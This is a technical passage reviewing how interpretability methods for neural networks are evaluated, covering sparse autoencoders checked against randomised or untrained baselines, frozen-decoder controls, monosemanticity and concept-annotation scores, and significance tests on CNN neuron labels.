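In detection, the language model reads the explanation and an unmarked passage, and decides whether the passage contains any token that activates the latent. Both tests cost much less than the method Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2, which predicts the activation on every token. EleutherAI, a research group that released software for such tests, puts the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

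### Scores that overlap

Heap and colleagues plot most of their results as curves, but they also print scores for 80 randomly chosen latents from Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers in each version. These give the following average AUCs for fuzzing:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | All layers | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Fully randomised | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
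| Randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With only 16 latents per version, each figure in the first column has a standard error of about 0.03 or less, so the differences among the top four rows mean little. In the curves based on 100 latents per SAE, the trained and randomised models also overlap, and the control is near chance. Detection results follow a similar pattern.

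As the previous section described, Chen found that the number of marked tokens could reveal the answer in a test of this kind. If a clue like that explained these scores, the control would probably have scored above chance too, but it did no better than guessing.

A high fuzzing score doesn't mean that a latent is monosemantic. The explanation for one latent in the fully randomised model was a set of nouns including "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". The explanation for a latent at step 0 listed "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration". Both scored 0.92. Taken at face value, these explanations describe latents that respond to several unrelated words, and they score well because they list those words correctly.

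Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations did not distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones either. Explained variance and the similarity between original and reconstructed activations were close for both, and often far lower for the control. The models whose noise matched the size of the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, which suggests that some of these measures depend on weight scale.

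One standard measure replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This measure can't be used to compare trained and untrained models, because an untrained model predicts text very badly with either the original activations or the reconstruction.

The overlap depends on model size. Scores for randomised versions of Pythia-70M were relatively low, but the gap between randomised and trained models narrowed as model size increased. Apart from the control, every version scored higher in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs can have more specific latents, which are easier to explain. This is plausible, since the SAEs for Pythia-70M have about 33,000 latents for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, while those for Pythia-6.9B have about 262,000.

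Another of their checks, however, makes it unlikely that the number of latents is the whole reason. On Pythia-1B they trained much smaller SAEs, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their explanations scored about as well as before. This is a second failure of the score, since it barely reflected a large drop in SAE quality.

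The pattern also held with ten times as much training text on two of the models, and on Pythia-160M with between 16 and 128 times as many latents as dimensions. However, all the models belong to one family, and the same language model wrote and judged the explanations.

### Counting tokens

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ even where the scores did not. Many SAE latents are active on a single token, and an explanation such as "the word vegetables" is easy to write and easy to check. To measure this, they took the passages that activate a latent most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is

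H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. If its activation is spread evenly over k tokens, the entropy is log k, so entropy rises as the latent becomes less specific. The values Heap and colleagues report seem to be on a compressed scale, because latents in the control, which respond to many different tokens, reach only about 0.5.

Unlike the AUC, entropy distinguishes the trained model from the three randomised models. Among the trained model's printed latents, entropy averages 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 and 0.52 in layers 16 to 28. For the randomised models, the average stays between 0.07 and 0.16 in both ranges. The curves for all the sampled latents also show that the trained model's latents become less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those of the randomised models do not.

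High entropy alone does not make a latent interpretable. The control's latents average 0.52 in the later layers, the same as the trained model's, because they respond to unrelated tokens. Only the trained model has latents that respond to many different tokens and still have a good explanation. One at layer 16 responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers and postcodes, with an entropy of 0.41 and an AUC of 0.96. Another, at layer 20, responds to parts of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.90. Three of the 16 printed latents from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4 and an AUC above 0.85, and none of the other 64 do. I chose those cutoffs after seeing the data, so the count is only an illustration.

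Heap and colleagues present entropy as a rough proxy for how abstract a latent is. A latent that was active on "bank" only where the word means the side of a river would have an entropy of 0, although recognising that meaning takes more than looking up a token. Like the top-image measures for vision models, entropy also describes only the strongest activations.

### Selective without having learned anything

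Latents from the fully randomised model score 0.87, compared with 0.49 for the control, which has all its trained weights. The randomised model has no trained weights, but it still has a consistent vector for each token, and that seems to be enough to produce high scores.

Simple algebra shows how random layers can preserve such information. Suppose the activations x are a mixture of many possible ingredients, few of which are present at once:

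x = Dz + noise

Here z lists the amount of each ingredient, mostly zeros, and each column of D is the direction of one ingredient. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Random weights change the directions of the input's components but leave the components themselves just as sparse, so an SAE can search for the new directions as it would for the old ones. If text is a sparse mixture, because any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics, then random weights will preserve that structure.

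Real transformers also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with one hidden layer. They compared artificial data, made from 512 features represented in 256 dimensions with about five active at a time, with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could describe the artificial data with far fewer active latents than the noise. Afterwards, the difference almost disappeared because the output was fairly sparse for both inputs. Passing real word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to describe sparsely.

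Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. But sparsity alone would not explain the scores, because an explanation can fit only if the latent's activity correlates with something in the text.

These latents differ from the noise units in the invented layer, whose labels were all false. A latent that responds only to "vegetables" is selective, and its label is correct. But its selectivity comes from the text and the SAE, so it does not show that the model learned about vegetables. An untrained baseline tests whether training produced a property, and a unit can fail that test while being perfectly selective.

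### Two cases where training showed

Bricken and colleagues (2023) earlier compared trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer, and the explanation scores did distinguish the two. Many latents from the random version responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Others were active on apparently arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers found no sensible explanation for them.

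The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest model, and both studies found many single-token latents. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the neurons inside the layer, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries the token's embedding forward directly and may make single-token latents easier to find. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the reason for the different scores remains uncertain.

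The second case is chess. As Heap and colleagues report, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that language is unusual because its sparse structure corresponds to meaning, since a rare word such as "serendipitous" is also a concept. Useful chess concepts need not be rare or match a single token. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the positions of the pieces, which result from many earlier moves, so there is no particular reason to expect a random network to compute it.

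This suggests that properties that depend on combining many tokens make a much fairer test than those that can be identified from individual tokens. A random network will probably appear to represent a property of individual tokens, so a high score is weak evidence that a trained network learned it.

### Testing findings against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes routinely making this comparison for every interpretability method. It uses the test described earlier, which counts how many randomised networks do at least as well as the real one. The researcher must first choose a score for how well an explanation fits, and a way to randomise the network that keeps its architecture but removes the mechanism in question.

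If the real network were no different from the randomised ones, it would pass at the 5 percent level at most 5 percent of the time, however few randomised networks there are. Using only a few just makes real differences harder to detect.

The paper applies the test to probes, simple linear models that predict a property from a layer's activations. In the film-review experiment described earlier, no layer of BERT passed, though the later layers showed a clear upward trend. Probes for parts of speech, trained on 500 sentences, were most accurate in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers significantly outperformed the randomised copies.

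The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. "Vegetables" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can identify the token will usually get its part of speech right, and random layers preserve token identity. The comparison with randomised networks measures what training added, whereas a comparison with random guessing also counts information that was already in the input.

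In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location (R² = 0.45). Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. A slight improvement can be this many standard deviations when the randomised networks all give nearly the same result, so the figure shows that the improvement is real, not that it is large.

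This baseline measures something different from the one used for BERT. Researchers can keep the embeddings to see what the later layers add to them, or randomise all the weights to see what training as a whole contributed. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained model, or rotating the activations as Network Dissection did, and asks researchers to report which baseline they chose.

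The choice of metric matters just as much. Trained Pythia-6.9B would probably fail the test on average fuzzing score but might well pass on the entropy of latents in later layers. The share of latents with both high entropy and a good explanation would be more informative than either metric.

Computing time is a practical obstacle for SAEs. *The Dead Salmons* notes that some baselines need only one run of the network, but every randomised network needs its own SAEs. Heap and colleagues spent about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of Pythia-6.9B, and about one hour for each version of Pythia-70M. Using 20 randomised networks, the number needed for a p-value below 0.05, would take about 1,400 hours for the large model and 20 for the small one.

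### Several explanations that all pass

*The Dead Salmons* calls beating a randomised network a low bar. A probe can show that a layer contains information without showing that the network uses it. Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network equally well, a harder problem that the paper calls non-identifiability.

Suppose a spam filter has two components, A and B, that each detect spam, and it raises the alarm if either is active. One researcher switches off everything except A, sees that the filter still works, and concludes that A is responsible for the alarm. Another does the same with B. The two explanations are equally simple, fit perfectly, and would easily beat a baseline of filters with random weights. A more specific test, switching off only A, can expose the mistake. The alarm would stop if A alone were responsible, but B keeps it going.

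Labels can be ambiguous in a similar way. If the passages that activate a latent most strongly all contain the word "vegetables", the labels "the word vegetables" and "plants that people eat" may fit them equally well. Comparing the latent with latents from random networks won't settle which label is right, but testing it on passages about carrots and spinach that never use the word would.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all explanations that fit about equally well, and treating any limit on the candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. A label budget of one instead discards near ties, like those of the invented unit B.

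## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and froze part of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored close to normal ones on three common tests. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the right answer is known.

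### Artificial data with known features

An SAE should find the directions that a network uses to represent features, but nobody has a list of those directions for a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. The most common features appeared in about 6 percent of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, which is exactly the capacity the task needs.

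Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Each latent has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder vector was above 0.8.

Three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71 but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, recovered 297 features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which sets the limit separately for each input, recovered 43 percent. In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK reached an explained variance of 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK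 recovered 99.9 percent, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Even three matches are more than chance would produce, because the closest of 3,200 random vectors would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35. But an SAE can reconstruct most of the variation in its data without finding the directions that produced it.

TopK succeeded, so the task was possible, but it was hard. With 20 features of strength 1 present, the overlaps between random directions add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to each feature's dot product. About 40 absent features would then score above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present.

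The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones. On a benchmark with related features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. But on a real language model, frozen versions of TopK did almost as well as the trained version, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage probably comes from the artificial set-up.

### Three ways to freeze an SAE

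The encoder decides when each latent is active, and the decoder gives each latent its direction. Korznikov and colleagues fixed or restricted one of them at a time:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights decide which inputs excite each latent, but the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The encoder learns freely.

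They trained these versions and normal SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, both open language models. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents each.

The interpretability test was a version of detection, in which a language model uses a latent's description to predict which passages activate it. The test covered 200 latents with 100 passages each. Half of the passages activated the latent, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.5.

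Sparse probing starts from a concept, such as a profession or the sentiment of a review. It picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then measures how accurately that latent predicts the concept. Guessing also scores 0.5 here. In effect, sparse probing gives every concept its best latent, just as a label budget gives every unit its best concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

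The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latent values can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, it replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

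### Two baselines behind three comparisons

The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE (the body of the paper gives 0.88). The table shows the other results for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma's layer 12.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
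| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For probing, the paper's abstract compares the frozen decoder's 0.69 with the fully trained autoencoder's 0.72. For editing, it compares the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 with 0.72. No single baseline comes close on every test, because the frozen decoder does badly at editing and the soft-frozen decoder is clearly worse at probing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each test also favours the baselines slightly, since the highest of several scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

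An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would never disturb the others either. Measured from that baseline rather than from zero, the frozen decoder has only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage.

On the other two layers, nearly every version, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen decoder on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. The versions scored nearly the same on these layers because the edits hardly worked for any of them.

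Some of the remaining differences are real. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen versions 30 times on each test, using three runs of each. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the probing comparisons and 20 of the editing comparisons, while chance alone would produce one or two on each test. With only three runs, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the other comparisons.

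*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much such scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same SAE. For an SAE on the same layer of Gemma, a difference between two single scores was reliable only if it reached 0.016 on interpretability, 0.035 on probing with one latent and 0.004 on editing. By this standard, the gap in interpretability is probably real, though small, and a single run could not establish the gap in probing. The soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 in editing passes Chanin's threshold, but that threshold doesn't account for differences between training runs. The editing scores in Korznikov and colleagues' table have standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05, so the lead isn't evidence that the soft-frozen decoder is better at editing.

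### How random are the baselines?

All three baselines learn something. A label describes the inputs that activate a latent, and those depend on the encoder. Both decoder baselines train the encoder freely, so their readable latents don't show that random units get good labels. The frozen-encoder baseline is much closer to the random directions tested in BERT and Llama. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, though that is still a sizeable minority for latents with random encoder weights.

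The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random even in its directions. If d is a vector's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the vector can move to

v = 0.8d + 0.6u

when all three have length 1. This v has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with u. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size. A similarity of 0.6 with a direction that the vector originally had nothing to do with is thus a great deal of learning.

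Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has less than a one in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any latent. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can be useful without one. The closest of 73,728 random starting points would have a similarity of about 0.09 with the feature, and that latent could then move until its similarity was about 0.67. This is below the 0.8 standard for recovery in the artificial data, but the latent could still represent much of the feature.

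A further experiment shows that even a small movement of the decoder directions can improve editing. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but the score was 0.56 when the same kind of random starting directions could not move at all. Freezing the directions therefore removes about two thirds of the tightly restricted decoder's advantage over an edit that does nothing. Probing accuracy was slightly higher with frozen directions (0.67) than with a minimum similarity of 0.95 (0.64), which makes sense because a probe uses the latents' activations and not their decoder directions.

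The restriction may also be mild compared with normal training. Korznikov and colleagues found that a tenth of the way through training, an unrestricted SAE's decoder vectors still had similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting points, although reconstruction was already nearly as good as it would get. They suggest that SAEs may succeed largely by making small adjustments to random directions, but do not claim to have confirmed this. If normal SAEs stay that close to their starting points, that would explain why a rule keeping them there does little damage.

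Scores that barely change when the decoder is random cannot show that an SAE has learned the right decoder directions. The trained directions may still be right, because an SAE with perfect directions might get the same score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example from artificial data in which probing accuracy was above 0.99 for SAEs whose average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also found that two other benchmark scores, which measure the effects of removing selected latents, could fall as training continued, so anyone relying on them might prefer a barely trained SAE.

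More specific tests can detect a random decoder. Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They tested whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as changing the names in the sentence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones.

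In the February version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In a later version, they described the findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The results from the frozen baselines fit the later description better. The tests on artificial data are stronger evidence against SAEs themselves, because most designs failed to find directions that the data contained.

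### A score for monosemanticity

Researchers who study image models often score monosemanticity directly, without writing a description. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score, or MS. It measures whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The activations aₙ and aₘ are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images according to a separate vision model. Pairs that both activate the unit strongly count most. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but the scores of 1.00 that it reports would then require all the images to be nearly identical.)

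MS agrees reasonably well with human judgment. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. Their choices matched MS in 79 percent of cases overall. Agreement rose from 56 percent when the two units had almost equal scores to 94 percent when their scores were very different.

Pach and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes on CLIP. In one layer, the highest score of any latent was 0.61 when the SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. But a wider SAE has more chances to produce one very high score, and a latent active on only two near-identical photographs would score about 1. In another comparison, scores across all the latents fell once the SAE was more than four times as wide as the layer, and the widest SAEs scored lower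 overall than one no wider than the layer. The study used the model's own neurons as its baseline, so it doesn't show how an untrained SAE would score.

### Matching latents to birds and everyday objects

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used two photo collections in which people had marked the concepts: CUB, with 312 bird attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, with 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two vision models and proposed two new scores.

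MATCHScore measures how well latents detect the annotated concepts. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. The basic version gives each concept the latent with the highest F1 and averages these F1 values over all concepts. A second version can combine up to three latents:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the concept.
2. Set aside the images with the concept that this latent already covers.
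3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining images, and count the concept as detected if either latent is active.
4. Repeat once more, but stop early if the new latent does not improve the F1.

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast. One latent is active on 60 of them and on no other photographs, which gives an F1 of 0.75. If a second latent is active on another 30 of them and on no other photographs, the pair has an F1 of 0.95. A budget of one latent per concept would miss the second latent and make the SAE look worse than it is.

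TAPAScore tests whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. An image generator edits a photograph so that one attribute changes, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while everything else should stay the same. Then

TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the share of edited pictures in which the matched latents switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. If the latents for the added attributes switch on in 40 percent of pictures and off in 5 percent, Δ(added) is 0.35. If the latents for the removed attributes switch on in 10 percent and off in 30 percent, Δ(removed) is −0.20. The TAPAScore is then 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

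Editing images can show whether a latent responds to its labeled concept or to something related. In one SAE, the latent that best matched "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of them with no visible ball. If removing the ball from a picture leaves the latent active, it is probably responding to tennis.

Using CLIP, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with two null baselines: an untrained SAE and random activations. Their comparison included the existing scores MS, FMS (which trains a predictor to link latents to concepts) and CKNNA (which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original model remain neighbours in the SAE).

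| Score | Untrained SAE compared with trained SAEs | Random activations compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAScore | falls to near zero | falls to near zero |
| MATCHScore | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| MS | little change | little change |
| FMS | little change on birds, lower on COCO | little change on birds, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | higher | lower |

CKNNA probably rises because random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained SAE can keep neighbours together without learning any concepts.

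The failure of MS is more surprising, since it matches human judgments in comparisons of individual units. Part of the cause may be that Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all latents and all SAE sizes, which they acknowledge is not its intended use. In most of their smallest SAEs, 32 of the 128 latents are active at a time, so an average latent is active on a quarter of all images and can hardly be very selective. Also, the expected MS of random activations is the average similarity of the images in the collection, which could be high if the collection contains only birds. Whatever the cause, an average MS means little without the value for an untrained SAE for comparison.

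The new scores show that training gave these SAEs latents that follow human concepts better than random latents do. This is compatible with the frozen-decoder results, because MATCHScore and TAPAScore depend only on when latents are active and so test the encoder. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen encoder also did worse than a trained SAE. An SAE with a learned encoder and a random decoder might do well on both scores.

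The MATCHScore of an untrained SAE rises steadily with the number of latents, because each concept gets more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the untrained score at each size.

Even when an SAE beats an untrained one at matching annotations, its latents may not respond to the concepts in their labels. For TopK SAEs on birds, the corrected score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The latents of larger SAEs matched the annotations better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. On COCO, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for combined latents and negative for single ones.

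TAPAScore doesn't penalise responses to the wrong concept. Klotz and colleagues measured these separately by checking the latents matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. These latents switched on or off in 12 percent of cases on COCO and 21 percent on birds. The researchers consider these figures low, but the bird figure means that changing one attribute also switches the latents for about one in five of the others. Faulty edits probably account for some of this, since the researchers rejected about 11 percent of the 150 bird pairs they rechecked after automatic filtering.

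## Significance tests on scene-recognition neurons and on TabPFN

Untrained SAEs and randomised networks show what a labelling procedure produces when there is nothing to find, but running them takes computing time. A significance test instead calculates what chance would produce. One recent study applied such tests to single neurons in an image classifier, and another applied them to single neurons in a model that makes predictions from tables. The image study reports no correction for the number of neurons, though it did test its labels on new photographs. The table study made a strict correction but reports no test on new data.

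### Confirming labels with new photographs

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* repeats the 2023 work of Dalal, Sarker and colleagues on a scene classifier, using a different architecture and image collection. Their logic-based method, concept induction, looks for Wikipedia classes that separate the images that activate a neuron most from those that activate it least. The new network classifies ten kinds of scene with 93 percent accuracy, and the layer studied again has 64 neurons.

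The researchers tested each neuron's best label in two ways, using photographs that had played no part in choosing it. They searched Google Images for the label and collected up to 100 results. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the first 80 or so photographs activated the neuron. They used the remaining 20 in a Mann–Whitney test of whether the neuron was more active on them than on photographs found for other neurons' labels. Thirty-two of the 64 neurons had a confirmed label, and 29 of those labels also passed the Mann–Whitney test with a p-value below 0.05.

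The study evidently counts any activation above zero as "activated", which is a weak requirement, because every neuron that responded to fewer than half of the other photographs has a median activation of exactly zero on them. The confirmation step also doesn't account for how often the neuron responds to other things. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used the same rule and acknowledged that the 80 percent cutoff is "somewhat arbitrary".

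A neuron that was active on every photograph would confirm any label. Neuron 23, labelled "fence", comes fairly close, because it was active on 99 percent of the fence photographs and 78 percent of the others. If each photograph for an unrelated label independently had a 78 percent chance of activating it, the neuron would confirm that label more than a third of the time.

Many labels fail even this lenient test. Dalal and colleagues also applied it to labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4, using the earlier scene classifier. Of 64 neurons, 20 had a confirmed label from concept induction, 8 from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4. Nearly all of these labels then passed the Mann–Whitney test (19, 8 and 25, respectively).

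### Significant but not selective

Neuron 0 in the case study has the label "snowy mountain". In the second test, it was active on 95 percent of the snowy-mountain photographs and 53 percent of the other 1,260. The p-value is below 0.00001, and the test statistic corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90, so the neuron's activation clearly tends to be higher on snowy mountains. But the fact that it is active is only weak evidence of a snowy mountain, because it was active on 687 of the 1,280 test photographs, and just 19 of those came from the search for its label.

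That comparison is slightly biased against the neuron. Five other neurons have the same label, and the number of "other" photographs suggests that the 100 found for those neurons counted as errors. Even if neuron 0 was active on all 100 and we count them as correct, only about 17 percent of the photographs that activate it show a snowy mountain.

The "fence" neuron is even less selective. It was active on all 20 fence photographs and on 79 percent of the others, with a p-value of 0.0006. The "crosswalk" neuron can much more plausibly be called selective, since it was active on 95 percent of crosswalk photographs and 23 percent of the others. A count of the labels that passed the significance test includes both without showing this difference.

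Testing on new photographs solves one of the main problems with searching for labels. Concept induction chooses each neuron's label from about two million classes, but it uses different images to choose the label than to test it, so the test involves only one label per neuron. INVERT's p-values lack this protection because they are computed on the same images used to choose the label.

Testing many neurons requires a correction, but it makes little difference here. In 32 tests, one or two results would be significant by chance, far fewer than the 29 observed. With a Bonferroni correction, 26 labels would pass, whether the significance level is divided by 32 or by all 64. The more serious limitation is that the study did not run the procedure on random directions or an untrained network. A random direction in a trained network can also respond more strongly to some kinds of photograph, and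 it would do the same with new photographs.

In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) repeated the procedure after retraining the network. This time they confirmed 25 labels, of which 24 were significant. Neuron 0 was again labelled "snowy mountain", with almost the same percentages, but neuron 58 changed from "snowy mountain" to "desk". Retraining can give a neuron a different role, so this change doesn't show that either label was wrong. The drop from 32 confirmed labels to 25 is more informative, because it shows how much the count can vary between training runs.

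Their main experiment compared photographs with AI-generated pictures of the same kind of scene containing the same objects. When a confirmed neuron's label matched an object in the photograph, the photograph usually activated the neuron more strongly than the generated picture did. This happened in 66 percent of comparisons when the picture was generated from a text description and 74 percent when it was based on the photograph. A label that passes on photographs may therefore work less well on other kinds of image. Dalal and colleagues had noticed something similar with a crosswalk neuron. The crosswalk images shown as failing to activate it were mostly computer-generated.

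### Error margins

The high response rates to other images led to a follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), which gave each label an error margin. This is the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron beyond a chosen level. The study covered up to three labels per neuron and four levels: above zero, and above 20, 40 and 60 percent of the neuron's maximum.

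| Label | Neurons | Label's images above zero | Other images above zero | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 96% | 85% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| Mountain | 43 | 99% | 89% | 64% | 23% | 4% |
| Buffet | 62 | 84% | 33% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 99% | 70% | 27% | 7% | 1% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95% | 29% | 3% | 0.2% | 0% |

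Neuron 43 passes the 80 percent rule for both "mountain" and "central reservation", the strip that divides a motorway, because it is active on nearly everything. The 2023 study describes its activation threshold as 80 percent of the maximum, but it probably counted any activation above zero. Its figures for the "mountain" neuron, 99 and 89 percent, match the table's figures for that easier standard.

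Requiring several neurons to be active at once distinguishes a concept's images from others much better than relying on one neuron. Three "skyscraper" neurons are active together on 95 percent of skyscraper images but only 29 percent of other images. This supports Dalal and colleagues' view that information is spread over groups of neurons.

Raising the threshold also reduces the error margin, but the published tables give the response to the label's own images only at the lowest threshold, so we can't tell how many buffets neuron 62 misses when the error margin is 4 percent. AlexNet's butterfly neuron was very precise at its highest activations, but it missed 95 percent of the butterflies at that level.

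The paper also misinterprets the margin. It states that when neuron 62 exceeds 20 percent of its maximum, it has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12 percent of cases. But the 12 percent is how often the neuron exceeds this threshold on images without a buffet. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. The neuron would exceed the threshold on at most 84 of these and on about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so about 94 percent of its detections would be wrong.

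To check whether the margins hold elsewhere, Dalal and colleagues measured them again on 1,050 images from the collection used to train the network, after paying people to add missing labels. The margins fell for many concepts. For "building and dome", the margin above 20 percent of the maximum fell from 45 to 6 percent, but it rose from 12 to 26 percent for "buffet" and from 7 to 16 percent for "crosswalk".

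They then ran 132 Mann–Whitney tests, one for each of 33 labels at each threshold, to see whether the rates were lower on the second set of images. Seventy-two had p-values below 0.05, when chance would produce about seven, so many of the decreases are real even though the paper mentions no correction for multiple testing. They then selected the labels with significant decreases and used another test to show that the rates for those labels had decreased as a group. The selection almost guaranteed that result, so it adds no evidence.

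In a later version of the paper, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler acknowledge that the buffet neuron behaves differently on the two sets of images but argue that such differences strengthen the findings. For that neuron, the difference weakens them, because a user who relied on the first margin would expect fewer than half as many false alarms as the second set produced.

### Adding a minimum effect size

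The most recent study in this series, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), requires more of a label than statistical significance. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi studied networks trained on photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. They gave the networks small patches of each photograph and looked for labels based on measurable properties such as edges and texture. They chose each label on 70 percent of the images and tested it on the other 30 percent.

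A label needed a p-value below 0.05 and a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random image with the property activates the neuron more than a random image without it, minus the chance of the reverse. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67.

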